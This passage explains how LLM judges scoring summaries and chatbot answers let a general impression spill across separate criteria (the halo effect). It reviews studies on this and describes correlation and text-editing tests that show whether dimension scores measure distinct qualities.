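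The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how the scores will be used. Either method will probably do for finding the best of several clearly different systems, so the cheaper one makes sense. The methods will often give different answers when the task is to pick the best summary of one article or to select summaries for training a model. An evaluator can then take pairs of summaries that the methods rank in opposite orders and ask readers which one they prefer, without showing the scores. Only these pairs help with the choice, because on the others both methods prefer the same summary.

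### Different dimensions, the same judge

A judge that scores faithfulness, completeness and readability may not have measured three separate things, because a general impression of a text can influence every score. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. Someone who notices the wrong reopening date in the library summary might also lower its readability score, although "until November" is as easy to read as "until September". Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units", but wording criteria separately does not guarantee that a judge will apply them separately.

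Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, first noticed the problem in GPT-3.5's marks for SummEval. Its marks for different qualities correlated more strongly with each other than human marks did. Some matched human marks for another quality better than human marks for the quality being marked.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues edited texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage one quality. Human annotators checked which criteria each edit should affect. In one example, a summary reports advice to buy a Samsung tablet instead of an Apple one, and the edited version reverses the advice, which makes the sentence false but still grammatical. The table shows the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, after two kinds of edit.

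| Criterion | After a conflicting fact | After spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction of the source | 3.68 | 1.22 |
| Grammaticality | 2.78 | 3.65 |
| Fluency | 2.80 | 3.27 |
| Coherence | 2.91 | 1.16 |

A false statement lowered the grammar score by almost three points. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage to the quality being scored, but its scores were even more affected by damage to other qualities. Explicit instructions to consider only the named criterion helped slightly and unreliably. Each prompt contained only one criterion, so scoring criteria separately didn't prevent the problem.

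Both models are long obsolete, but later work found similar overlap. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model. Four judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and the correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.93, a single underlying score would account for about 94% of the variation in all five:

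share explained by one score = (1 + 4 × 0.93) / 5 = 0.944

Feuer and colleagues call this a lack of *discriminant validity*, the ability of scores to tell different qualities apart. Some of the overlap may be real, because a stronger chatbot tends to write answers that are more correct and more complete. Human marks on the same five criteria would show how much of it is real. When the judges scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

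The study also found that a judge's overall verdict can be only weakly related to the marks it gives on individual criteria. For GPT-4o-mini, the five criteria explained about 74% of the variation in the overall verdict. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning, they explained only 10% to 13%. An evaluator who wants the overall score to reflect the criteria should calculate it from them instead of asking the judge for a separate verdict.

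Sunkavalli's essay study comes closer to isolating the halo effect. It used a statistical model to remove the part of each mark predicted by the essay's quality and the judge's strictness, then measured how strongly the remainders of the five marks correlated. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Human raters showed the effect too, and on two sets of English essays that trained raters had also marked, no model judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two humans. The estimates varied a lot with the method of calculation, so it is still unclear whether the effect is stronger in models or people.

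Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the effect in five of six cheaper judges and roughly halved the median, from 0.31 to 0.16. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls their main method for the same reason. An evaluator who reports dimension scores should consider using separate calls even if joint scoring is equally accurate overall.

These halo studies used graded marks, so they don't show how much a general impression affects yes/no items. A general impression can influence a mark for faithfulness more easily than the answer to a question such as "Is the reopening date right?" But in RocketEval's experiment, small judges' answers to yes/no items depended on their earlier answers, so the risk remains.

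FineSurE's results show that scores for different dimensions can differ in useful ways. Song and colleagues used it to score summaries that eight models wrote of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first for faithfulness, GPT-4 Turbo for completeness and GPT-4o for conciseness. If the judge had based all three scores on one overall impression, the same model would probably have ranked first on all three.

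Much of this separation comes from FineSurE's design. Only the fact-checking prompt contains the source. Completeness and conciseness use the same matches but divide by different totals, so adding sentences to a summary can raise completeness and lower conciseness. The fact that different systems lead on different scores therefore shows that the three formulas provide different information, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect in the judge's underlying verdicts.

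### Testing whether dimensions are separate

An evaluator can test whether the scores measure separate qualities by using a sample of texts that people have marked on the same dimensions. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Judge's score | People's score for the same quality | Judge's faithfulness | Judge's completeness | Judge's readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.70 | – | 0.30 | 0.65 |
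| Completeness | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.35 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | – |

Each of the judge's scores should correlate more strongly with people's scores for the same quality than with the judge's other scores. Completeness passes easily, correlating at 0.60 with people's scores and at only 0.30 and 0.35 with the judge's other two. Faithfulness passes narrowly, with 0.70 against 0.65. Readability fails, because it correlates at 0.65 with the judge's faithfulness score but only 0.40 with people's readability scores. The judge seems to rate summaries as more readable when they are accurate.

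Before blaming the judge, the evaluator should check whether people's marks for faithfulness and readability are also correlated. If that correlation is also about 0.65, the two qualities may go together in these texts. If it is only 0.20, most of the overlap comes from the judge. The evaluator should also check whether people agree with each other about readability. FLASK's labellers hardly did, which limits how well any judge could match them.

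Editing a text gives a more direct test and needs few human marks. The evaluator changes one feature, such as the reopening date in an accurate summary of a library notice, and has the judge score both versions several times. The faithfulness score should fall, and the readability score should stay within its normal variation between runs. If readability falls too, the evaluator can try scoring it in a separate call that leaves out the notice, so that the judge can't check the date against it.
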